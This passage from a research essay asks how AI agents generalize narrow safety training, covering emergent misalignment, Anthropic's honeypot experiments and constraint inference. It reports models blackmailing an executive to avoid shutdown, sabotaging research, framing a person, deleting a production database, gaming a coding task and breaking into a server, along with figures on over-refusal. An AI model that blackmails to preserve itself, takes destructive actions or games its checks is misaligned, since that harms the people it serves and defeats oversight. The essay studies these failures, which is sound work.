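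Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that narrow training can bring out a distinct ethical persona. Their results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a model that had learned only a way of talking about ethics, which may be what happened. The deontological refusals in the training data referred to inviolable dignity and moral prohibitions, and the trained model used much the same vocabulary when it answered the questionnaire. A model's agreement with a principle is also weak evidence of how it will act, as the results on hateful claims in the study by Bianchi and colleagues showed.

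The other two constitutions gave less clear results. The helpful-only model already agreed with 93% of the statements about virtue, so there was little room for an increase. The broadly trained subordinate model hedged so much that its agreement with deferring to authority fell from 56.7% to 33.3%. It also gave harmful answers to 15.8% of all requests, compared with 4.4% to 7.8% for the other broadly trained models. That is some reason for concern about agents, since companies generally want them to follow instructions.

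Del Pinal and colleagues argue that developers should measure safety on familiar and unfamiliar requests separately, because the principles that work best on familiar requests may not carry over best to unfamiliar ones. The virtuous constitution produced the safest broad model, but the consequentialist one produced the safest model among those trained only on harassment. Every safety example in the study also included a reason for refusing, and no comparison group was trained on refusals without reasons, so some of the success may be evidence for the view that models should learn reasons.

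### The effect of longer answers

The evidence on realignment is weaker than it first seemed. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with ordinary safety training, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They used 6,000 questions, each with one risky answer and one safe answer. During training, they repeatedly gave the model eight harmless questions and counted how many of its answers were coherent but badly misaligned.

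At first the results looked like strong support for persona selection. Risky advice quickly made the model misaligned, and 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign it. In one version of the experiment, the model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice, as if the good persona had returned permanently.

Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They rewrote the answers to be about the same length and repeated the experiment. This time, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the difference in length largely explained the apparently rapid realignment, but they show the length-matched results only as a graph and don't say how many safe examples the model needed. They also tested only one model and used mainly one dataset. Their finding removes the best evidence that a few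 dozen examples can restore a lasting disposition, but it does not show that realignment fails.

Agent training could easily have the same flaw. An agent that stops and asks for permission produces a much shorter record than one that spends ten hours breaking into a server. A developer who trains on such pairs may be teaching the agent to prefer short records. (Del Pinal and colleagues report no control for length either. But a short answer to a request for a weapon can still be harmful, so length alone is unlikely to explain their results.)

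A larger study, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), found that realignment was easy to produce with more data. The researchers created datasets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They made models misaligned by training them on bad answers from one combination, then retrained them on good answers from another. Good answers from almost any combination reduced misalignment to nearly zero on a broad set of 240 prompts, whichever task had caused it.

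The study used 4,100 training prompts for each combination, so it provides little evidence about what a handful would do. Its models had also received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them. Askin and colleagues suggest this is one reason why a good teacher model could restore a bad student almost completely, while a bad teacher passed on only part of its misalignment. Reviving a disposition that extensive earlier training instilled may be much easier than creating one.

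### Narrow lessons come first

Schreiber and Goldstein raise a different difficulty, which is that narrow training doesn't reliably produce broad behavior. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and had them complete 240 sentences. In response to a prompt about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, a model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. Only two of the 12 models were consistently misaligned, both of them very large (235 billion and 671 billion parameters). Three more were misaligned in one of two training runs.

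The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned the coding task. DeepSeek-V3.1, the larger of the two models, had learned between 93% and 100% of the task by step 8 of 40, after about 1,000 examples. It was not yet significantly misaligned at that point. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein describe emergent misalignment as a result of overtraining.

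This helps anyone who wants to fine-tune a model without changing its character, but it could be a problem for a developer who wants penalties to generalize. If restraint develops the same way, an agent will learn to avoid the three penalized commands before it learns to avoid harm in general, and a developer who stops training as soon as the agent passes its training cases may stop too early. Nobody has shown that restraint develops this way, and Del Pinal and colleagues did not report results from intermediate stages of training.

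The pattern also depended on the subject of the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned on the sentence test. The misalignment appeared early, and the researchers could not avoid it while keeping 90% of the skill. They attribute this to the similarity between endangering patients and the harms in their test. Zhang and Weckauff's group found something similar when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They tried different learning-rate schedules, but no run learned the advice equally well while staying meaningfully better aligned.

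The comparison suggests that penalized examples will generalize sooner when the harm is obvious than when it is hidden in technical detail. Deleting a database looks more like the insecure code, because the command is short and routine and the harm depends on facts about backups that may not appear in the transcript.

### Spread without a character

Some broad changes may have nothing to do with characters, because fine-tuning can also make a model forget parts of its earlier safety training. The result would look much like a bad persona. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that were best aligned at the start deteriorated most (a correlation of −0.60), as we would expect if they were forgetting that training. But they caution that those models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

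Zhang and colleagues report a result that is harder to explain with the persona account. They trained models on chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated human answer to each. The low-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the high-rated ones also caused some. A good answer to a chemistry question does not suggest a malicious author, so something other than adopting a bad persona must have contributed. Zhang and colleagues think the persona account may describe a correlation better than it describes a mechanism.

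Askin and colleagues pretrained a small network from scratch on artificial sequences, so it had never read about people. Each task had two acceptable answers, and the researchers arbitrarily called one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They trained the network to give the aligned answer everywhere, then to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain. The change spread to other domains and, to a lesser extent, to other tasks. Broad generalization in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model used a concept of harm.

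The same experiment does support the broader claim that pretraining affects what spreads to other domains. On the hardest task, misalignment in other domains rose from about 7% to 15% when Askin and colleagues raised the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%.

In the main result of Del Pinal and colleagues, a helpful-only model learned to refuse requests in a category that its examples did not cover. Forgetting cannot explain this, because the model had no safety training to lose or recover. The effect was large, whether it came from a persona, a general concept of harm or a broad habit of refusing.

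### From hundreds of refusals to three penalties

All of this evidence comes from chat, and most of it from hundreds or thousands of examples. Bianchi and colleagues used as few as 100 examples, but drew them from many kinds of harmful request. Del Pinal and colleagues restricted the kind of request, but always used 500 examples. Neither study shows what happens when the examples are both few and alike, as they would be after a real incident.

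The models in these studies also learned only from good answers, not penalties. A good answer shows how a careful character behaves, while a penalty only lowers the probability of what the agent did, without specifying what it should do instead. In the calculation with the four administrators, a demonstration in which the agent safely frees some disk space would count heavily against the timid administrator, but another penalty for deleting the database would not.

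Refusing a harmful request also differs from avoiding harm during an innocent task. The server agent's task was to clear a full disk, and the harm came from how it did so. Rao and colleagues found evidence that the two are separate. Their misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong change on StrongREJECT, a standard test of compliance with harmful requests. So a model that has learned to refuse such requests may not have learned to avoid harmful means, and Del Pinal and colleagues measured only refusals in their experiment.

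Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment carried over easily from one subject to another within the same task, but less easily between tasks. Bad medical advice led to bad financial advice more readily than to bad critiques. If restraint follows the same pattern, what a model learns by refusing in conversation may carry over only weakly to operating tools, which is a different task even when the subject is the same.

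Among the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, broad misalignment increased with the number of parameters, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. Larger models may also generalize more broadly from good examples. If so, results from a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 would understate what a few examples can do for the agents of 2026. But the PocketOS deletion suggests that a larger model's better understanding of harm does not ensure better behavior.

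## The view that reasons generalize better than demonstrations

On this view, developers should train agents on explanations of why actions are wrong, because a reason indicates which facts about a situation matter, while a demonstration shows only what to do in it. This training is meant to make an agent consider the reasons against an action before taking it. The PocketOS agent could explain why deleting a database was wrong, but only after it had deleted one.

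Suppose a developer gives the server agent a demonstration in which it leaves the database alone and reports that the disk is full. The command rule, the restoration rule and the freeze rule are all consistent with this behavior. If the agent in the demonstration also writes that nobody authorized a deletion and that it has found no backup, only the restoration rule explains why it would mention those facts. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict every word of the response, so this demonstration trains the model to notice backups and authorization, which a penalty does not do. Because a language model writes its response in order, an explanation that comes before a command can also affect which command it issues.

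Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to stop Claude models from doing harm in *honeypots*, test scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful. In the best-known one, an agent reading a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful action 22% of the time on average across three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

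### Declining with and without good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first trained on scenarios much like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They collected responses, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on these transcripts, which totaled about 30 million *tokens* (words and word fragments). Despite the similarity between training and test, the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%.

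They then gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote the responses, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the trained model saw only the scenario and the response. They again kept only transcripts in which the AI declined. The best version of this data reduced the rate to about 3%, and enlarging it to about 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%.

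Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the right action teaches more when admirable reasoning comes with it, but the two example responses they publish only partly support this. In the one written without an extra instruction, an AI that handles boat repairs mostly analyzes its goals, then declines to sabotage a rival, giving the short reason that this would compromise its integrity. In the one written with the instruction, an AI works through its obligations at length, then plans to document the problem, object openly and use the proper channels. The better response therefore differs in what the AI does as well as in how it explains itself, so the experiment compares good responses with mediocre ones more than it compares responses that give reasons with responses that don't.

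Harmful actions also fell further when they put an instruction to "stop at nothing" in front of well-behaved responses during training. This result has little to do with reasons, because the change adds pressure to the prompt but no explanation to the response.

### Advising someone else

A model trained on near-copies of a test may score well only because it has learned the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In the published example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to act on more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number. It suggests letting the defenses act immediately when a measure is easy to reverse and does little damage, and requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service. An agent that applied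 this advice to its own work would follow something close to the restoration rule.

Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful actions, average of three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, declined | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, declined with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
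| The same, enlarged | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write the advice in several steps. Claude drafted a dilemma, revised it to be more realistic, and answered it while under an extra instruction to follow Anthropic's *constitution*, the document that sets out how Claude should think, behave and choose between goals. A fresh copy of Claude then read the conversation and the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to match it better. Skipping the revision of the dilemmas raised the rate of harmful actions to 2%, an increase within the margin of error, while skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, hardly better than no extra training.

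That last figure counts against the simplest version of the view. Advice about an ethical dilemma nearly always contains reasons, so the unrevised answers must have contained many, yet they achieved very little. The reasons may need to be of the right quality. But Kutasov and colleagues don't describe how the rewritten answers differed from the drafts, so the improvement could also come from better judgment about what to recommend.

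The model's explanations after training also don't show whether its ethical arguments caused it to refuse blackmail or merely accompanied the refusal. Before training, models that chose blackmail often gave reasons too, and one called its plan "an ethical gray area" before going ahead to protect its goal. After training on the advice, the model listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision. It had clearly learned to write better ethical arguments, but testing whether they caused the refusal would require an experiment that changes the arguments and leaves the rest of the response alone.

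### Narrow fixes and general ones

To test whether each fix generalized, Kutasov and colleagues ran the trained models through an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misbehavior than the three honeypots. According to Anthropic, training on near-copies of the honeypots did not improve scores on it. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best on the assessment's overall measure of misaligned behavior.

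The two datasets looked equally good on the honeypots, at about 1% each, but differed on a test unlike either of them. A developer who had only the honeypots could not have told them apart. Kutasov and colleagues call the narrow fix risky because it removes the symptom that would have alerted the developer while leaving most of the problem in place.

They see the same contrast in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the synthetic honeypots and reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on the honeypots. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the models differ in size and Anthropic made many other improvements to its data and rewards between them.

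*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found a similar difference between narrow and broad fixes. In the study, teams of Claude agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and reward hacking, in small open models. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it and saw the benchmark scores. One team worked on *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, and saw the score on only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the model's score before this training and a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

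Teams that had to improve several scores at once did better. For all ten kinds of misbehavior, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods also mostly worked when an auditing model invented new conversations to provoke the misbehavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the benchmarks the agents could see, Anthropic reports improvements of 26% to 96% of the gap.

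These fixes did hold on unseen scenarios, but Yueh-Han and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. They note that a model that lies under pressure fails differently from one that lies because someone told it to, and that a fix for one need not help with the other. Their test is therefore closer to a test of new scenarios within one hazard family than of a new family.

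A model could also easily score well by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, Yueh-Han and colleagues scored ten kinds of misbehavior together and rejected any version that had become less willing to help with harmless requests. The highest-scoring version beat the eventual winner on nine of the ten kinds but failed that check. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 failed it.

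### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach reasons without any conversations in which Claude faces or discusses a choice. They suspected that Claude was treating a honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in science fiction often do. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a sabotage scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied to the Claude character. The persona selection hypothesis would predict something similar.

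They therefore wrote new material for the model to read. Some of it discussed the constitution in the style of the blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers found in ordinary pretraining data. The rest was fiction about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on this material and then on a generic set of chats. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures are for blackmail alone and for a model with little other safety training, so they aren't comparable with the 22% above. The stories did not target blackmail, and the constitution does not directly mention the test scenarios.

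Unlike a demonstration, a story can describe what a character considered and why it decided as it did. Kutasov and colleagues wrote about 12,000 stories in which an AI handles criticism calmly, sets boundaries and copes with difficult conversations. Adding these to the documents reduced harmful behavior in the honeypots by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure why the stories helped. Any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well, and the researchers did not compare these stories with versions that left out the characters' reasoning.

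When Kutasov and colleagues turned the documents into questions and answers, the model remembered less of the constitution and made up more. They suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a chat in which an assistant states unfamiliar facts might teach the model that the assistant invents things.

A model could learn to recite a constitution without following it. The versions that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail least, which is some evidence that they were doing more than reciting it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This gap persisted in Opus 4.5, so some of what the models had learned was apparently still knowledge about a character that did not yet shape their own conduct.

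Any such lesson also has to survive later reinforcement learning, and there is some reason to expect training on documents to help. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a study in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviors taught by earlier fine-tuning, while behaviors from pretraining lasted much better. To test persistence directly, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout.

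However, the reinforcement learning in that test used only tasks meant to make the model harmless. Production training also includes long programming and research tasks, where an agent may get more reward by getting around an obstacle than by respecting it, as OpenAI's agent did when it copied the library it was supposed to rebuild. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in tasks that encourage it.

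### Reasons, quality or variety

The closest thing to a controlled test of reasons comes from outside Anthropic and uses much smaller models. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took 256 examples from the safety dataset of Bianchi and colleagues, whose models had become too cautious about harmless questions. Kim and Kim split each refusal into a stock phrase ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They then trained open models on 1,024 ordinary examples plus the phrases alone, the explanations alone or both.

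The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The middle column is an average over four collections of harmful requests, many of them disguised to get past a model's defenses. The right-hand column shows results on harmless questions that contain alarming words.

| Safety responses in training | Failures on adversarial harmful requests (Llama / Mistral) | Harmless questions answered (Llama / Mistral) |
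|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 25% / 27% | 48% / 56% |
| Explanation only | 20% / 15% | 71% / 75% |
| Both | 21% / 16% | 39% / 49% |

Training on explanations made both models harder to trick, with the same number of examples. It reduced needless refusals only when the stock apology was removed. Models trained on both refused more harmless questions than models trained on the apology alone. This is likely because the apology comes first, so the explanation comes too late to affect whether the model refuses. Consistent with this, moving the apology to the end of the response raised the share of harmless questions Llama answered from 39% to 60%.

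The content of the explanation also mattered. Llama answered 80% of the harmless questions after training on explanations that named the specific act, such as counterfeiting money, and 66% when the explanations referred only to "this kind of behavior". The view predicts this difference, because a model learns what to look for from a specific reason. However, Llama also answered a slightly larger share of harmful requests after training on the specific explanations (5% against 2% on one test).

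Kim and Kim did not hold out any category of harm, so their results concern disguised requests and harmless ones that look harmful more than new hazards. Explanations are also longer than stock phrases, which gives a model more text to learn from, and Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length can produce a large and misleading effect. Kim and Kim's study is still better evidence for reasons than the honeypot experiments, because it kept the requests the same and changed as little of the wording as possible.

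Other results suggest that developers can get broad improvement without teaching explanations. Kutasov and colleagues took simple chat tasks in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the request, added descriptions of tools the model never needed and longer, more varied background instructions. Training on a mixture that included these tasks improved behavior on the honeypots faster than training on the simple chats alone. The gain was small but noticeable, and it must have come from variety, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the new instructions.

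A larger challenge comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations about realistic problems in fields such as medicine, law and engineering, and rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. One type of scenario involved a risky update to a machine's built-in software, where a good answer would introduce the update in stages. The model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and scores were significantly worse on three.

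Jagadeesh and colleagues then restricted the new conversations to health, and the resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. This is among the most encouraging results available for developers who have examples from only one hazard family, though the health conversations covered many traits and were far more varied than repeated incidents would be.

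The model in this study learned from rewards, without written explanations to imitate. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model improved significantly on none of ten representative evaluations, compared with seven under the original reward. This counts against the idea that exposure to varied dilemmas is enough. The gains under the original reward also mean that reasons are not strictly necessary for broad generalization, provided that the grader judges each response by the right principle. Rewards and reasons are hard to separate fully here, because some of the rewarded traits, such as being open about one's reasoning, would encourage the model to explain itself.

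The health result also came with some added caution, though this wasn't measured separately for the health-only model. The model trained on all fields refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%, and 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%. Refusals don't account for the whole improvement, because the new model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases that neither model refused.

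The training method can matter as well as the data. Yueh-Han and colleagues had automated researchers work on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap, even though they could invent any training data they wanted. The figure rose to 18.7% when agents could also train the model to stay close to the answers of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% when they had no restrictions. The test covered one problem in one 2-billion-parameter model, and Yueh-Han and colleagues treat it as a case study.

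Many of the automated researchers taught the relevant distinction by contrast instead of explanation. For deception, one proposed method showed the model pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to continue the first and correct the second. Since nothing else differed, the model could tell which to do only from whether the statement was true. According to the proposal, training the model just to disregard added text could teach it to ignore legitimate instructions too. For the server agent, a similar pair would be a hazardous case and a benign one that differ only in the backup.

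Good explanations probably help, particularly in helping models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But it remains unproven that explanations are what made Anthropic's training generalize. The rewritten advice was better reasoned, but it also recommended better actions and came from a more varied source than the honeypots, and no experiment separates these effects. Kutasov and colleagues list quality and diversity among their main lessons and say that they cannot fully explain why their methods work.

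### From a few incidents to thousands of examples

None of these experiments trained a model on a handful of examples. Even the efficient advice dataset has 3 million tokens, or two to three thousand conversations if most are about as long as the published one. Yueh-Han and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, mostly from simple templates and public datasets. This training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the released model closed 72%. But the early version had already been through some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 chose its examples to raise that same score.

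The large numbers are less of an obstacle than they seem, because nobody had to observe thousands of real incidents. To make the advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a short summary of the behavior that worried them and had it draw up relevant principles from the constitution. Claude then invented situations to test each principle. A developer with three penalized episodes could do the same, starting from a short description of how an agent destroyed data that nobody could restore.

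Here the developer and the model that writes the data generalize from the three penalties to a broad rule, and the agent learns from thousands of examples that already reflect that rule. In the simplest version of the question, the agent has to make that generalization by itself. If the developer and the model state the rule too narrowly, the data will be too narrow as well. For example, a summary that mentioned only destroyed data might lead to thousands of excellent arguments about backups and none about leaked passwords.

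The experiments also focus on temptation. A honeypot presents a conflict between a goal and an ethical rule, and the agent usually notices it. An administrator who deletes the wrong disk may never realize there was anything to weigh, and then the ability to reason well about dilemmas would not help. Anthropic has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, including the Opus 4.6 model behind the PocketOS agent. A perfect score on blackmail tests evidently does not guarantee that an agent will be careful with a database. Still, one founder's account cannot show that the training failed, and the methods may well have prevented other incidents.

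Nearly all the evidence that reasons generalize better in agents also comes from one company's models, scored on that company's tests. Opus 4.5 and its successors never blackmail anyone in the original scenarios, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models and acknowledge that other laboratories may get different results. The OpenAI study is independent evidence that good conduct can spread widely, but it did not compare responses with and without reasons.

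## The view that the agent should infer the rule behind safe behaviour

On this view, the agent should work out what people were avoiding when they acted safely, and then avoid it in every task. Administrators seldom explain why they left a database alone, but their choices can offer clues. Suppose an administrator with a full disk spends forty minutes compressing old logs, when deleting the database would have taken a second. She passed up the easiest way to clear the disk, so she was probably avoiding something.

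Researchers call this *constraint inference*. A *constraint* is a limit on states or actions that applies whatever the agent's task. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but a lion is sitting on it, so an expert takes the upper one. The agent isn't told about the lion, but it can infer from the expert's choice that the expert had some reason to avoid the lower bridge.

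*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent that just imitates the expert needs new demonstrations for every new task. If the agent learns the constraint instead, it can combine it with the reward for a task that no expert has demonstrated. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

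This approach suits catastrophes because the examples are of safe behavior, and nobody has to cause a disaster to produce one.

### Why a detour counts as evidence

The standard calculation comes from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the agent knows the demonstrator's reward and that the demonstrator pursues it imperfectly. They describe such a person with the *maximum-entropy* model, which favors high-reward behavior and is otherwise as random as possible, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. Let *τ* be a trajectory (a full sequence of states and actions) and *C* a set of constraints. Then

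*P*(*τ* | *C*) = exp(*βR*(*τ*)) / *Z*(*C*) if *τ* breaks no constraint in *C*, and 0 otherwise.

*R*(*τ*) is the total reward of the trajectory, and *β* measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses high-reward trajectories. At *β* = 0, the demonstrator chooses at random. *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(*βR*) over every trajectory that *C* allows, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

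Adding a constraint removes trajectories from that sum. *Z*(*C*) shrinks, so each remaining trajectory becomes more probable. Suppose that a demonstrator under no constraint would take one of the forbidden trajectories with probability *p*. Adding the constraint then makes *N* demonstrations that respect it more likely by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *p*))^*N*.

A constraint has zero likelihood if any demonstration breaks it. The best constraint is therefore the one that forbids as much high-reward behavior as possible without forbidding anything in the demonstrations.

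For example, suppose the direct route to the goal in a grid runs through one cell, and an unconstrained walker would pass through that cell 70% of the time. Five demonstrators all go around it. The table shows how strongly their detours suggest a rule against entering the cell, and how strongly they would suggest one if an unconstrained walker were less likely to enter it.

| Chance that an unconstrained walker enters the cell | Factor after one detour | Factor after five detours |
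|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 | 411 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.69 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 1.005 |

Five detours around the tempting cell are strong evidence of such a rule. An agent that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the rule would now put them at about 2.4 to 1 against. Five demonstrations that miss the 0.1% cell provide almost no evidence, because people would rarely enter it anyway. The agent would need about 6,000 of them to learn as much as it did from the five detours.

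The same thing happened in a test by Scobee and Sastry. Their 9×9 grid had a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left. The method did not find the rule because the goal was at the bottom right, so hardly anyone would have moved that way even without the rule.

Demonstrations therefore contain almost no evidence about hazards that never tempted the demonstrator. This is less damaging than it sounds, because agents often do harm when it is a tempting way to finish a task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly discussing tasks that no model had ever solved. But a capable agent may be tempted by shortcuts that a human administrator never knew about. If the agent assumes that she did know about them, it will wrongly conclude that she chose to avoid them, and it will be more cautious than it should be.

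### Telling the three rules apart

Safe demonstrations can rule out the bad rules for the server agent, which repeated penalties for the same command cannot do. An administrator who compresses logs has changed something, so her demonstration contradicts the freeze rule. If she later uses the dangerous command to delete a spare copy, with a tested backup and the owner's written request, that demonstration contradicts the command rule too. Of the three rules, only the restoration rule fits both demonstrations.

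Other rules also fit, such as one against deleting anything with "production" in its name. Among the rules that fit, the calculation favors the one that forbids the widest range of tempting behavior. The memorization view describes the opposite tendency, in which the agent settles on the narrowest rule that is easy to represent.

However, the preference for broad rules is useless when taken to its limit, because the agent could then only repeat what it had seen. Scobee and Sastry note that if the agent may consider any set of constraints, the best answer will always be to forbid everything that the demonstrations do not contain.

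*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to penalize each constraint, with a weight that balances the gain in probability against the size of the constraint set. Suppose we subtract the penalty from the natural logarithm of the likelihood. With five detours, a constraint on the tempting cell raises that logarithm by 6.02 and a constraint on the 0.1% cell raises it by 0.005, so any penalty between those two numbers keeps the first constraint and drops the second. The penalty protects against spurious rules, but it also removes real rules for which there is little evidence.

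Scobee and Sastry used a different remedy, an algorithm that considers only constraints that forbid a single state, action or feature. At each step it adds the constraint that rules out the most remaining probability, and it stops when another would hardly improve the match between predicted and observed behavior. With 100 demonstrations in the 9×9 grid, it recovered most of the true constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, it matched the demonstrations very closely, but many of its constraints were false.

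The researchers also tested the algorithm on sixteen volunteers, who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They estimated what the walkers wanted from earlier walks across the empty room. The algorithm correctly inferred that something was in the middle of the floor, but it also marked three cells as off-limits that were not part of the obstacle. For a developer with only a handful of demonstrations, false constraints like these are probably a bigger problem than missing ones, at least for hazards on otherwise attractive routes.

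### Moving a constraint to a new body or task

The main claim for this view is that a learned constraint will still work when the agent's task changes. Anwar and colleagues tested this with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Moving backwards was easier than moving forwards, but a hidden constraint forbade going more than three units back. The learner received 45 demonstrations of 500 steps each from an expert that respected the limit.

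Anwar and colleagues trained a neural network to classify each state and action as allowed or not, because the robot's state consisted of 113 numbers and they could not try every possible constraint, as they could in a small grid. They alternated between training the robot to earn as much reward as it could under the current constraint and training the network to be stricter about things the robot did and the expert did not. An extra term in the training pushed the network to allow as much as possible.

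They then gave the learned constraint to two new agents. One was an Ant with two legs disabled. The other was a point-shaped robot that earned reward for moving counterclockwise around a large circle, so both its body and its task were new. According to the paper's graphs, both agents reached expert-level performance.

The comparison methods failed after the transfer. One of them, adapted from a well-known imitation method, had done as well as Anwar and colleagues' method on the original Ant. After the transfer it never violated the constraint, but it earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, apparently because it had forbidden far too much. A developer would have missed this problem by looking only at the original task or only at violations after the transfer.

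In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, an agent was meant to drive around a track and collected 3 points each time it moved onto a golden tile. Without a constraint, it cheated by stepping back and forth on one tile, which earned more points than driving around the track could. With a constraint learned from a single 200-step demonstration, it performed at expert level. This is encouraging for anyone with few examples, although the track was tiny and the agent could only go clockwise or counterclockwise.

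These transfers changed the agent but not the location of the hazard. Anwar and colleagues also had to retrain the constraint for the point robot using only horizontal position, since the two robots shared nothing else. They knew that position mattered. A constraint expressed in positions could not identify a different kind of danger, such as overheating. For the server agent to avoid leaking passwords after watching people avoid deletions, its rule has to refer to something both harms share, such as being impossible to undo.

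### Several tasks are better than one

Kim and colleagues looked for a way to stop constraints from becoming too broad. They argue that the problem comes from watching an expert do only one task. The expert then has no reason to visit most safe places, so the learner cannot distinguish them from dangerous ones.

The experiment used a simulated maze in which a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so. The learner was not given the locations of the walls. It received expert demonstrations of ten tasks, each going from one of two starting positions to a cell in the rightmost column.

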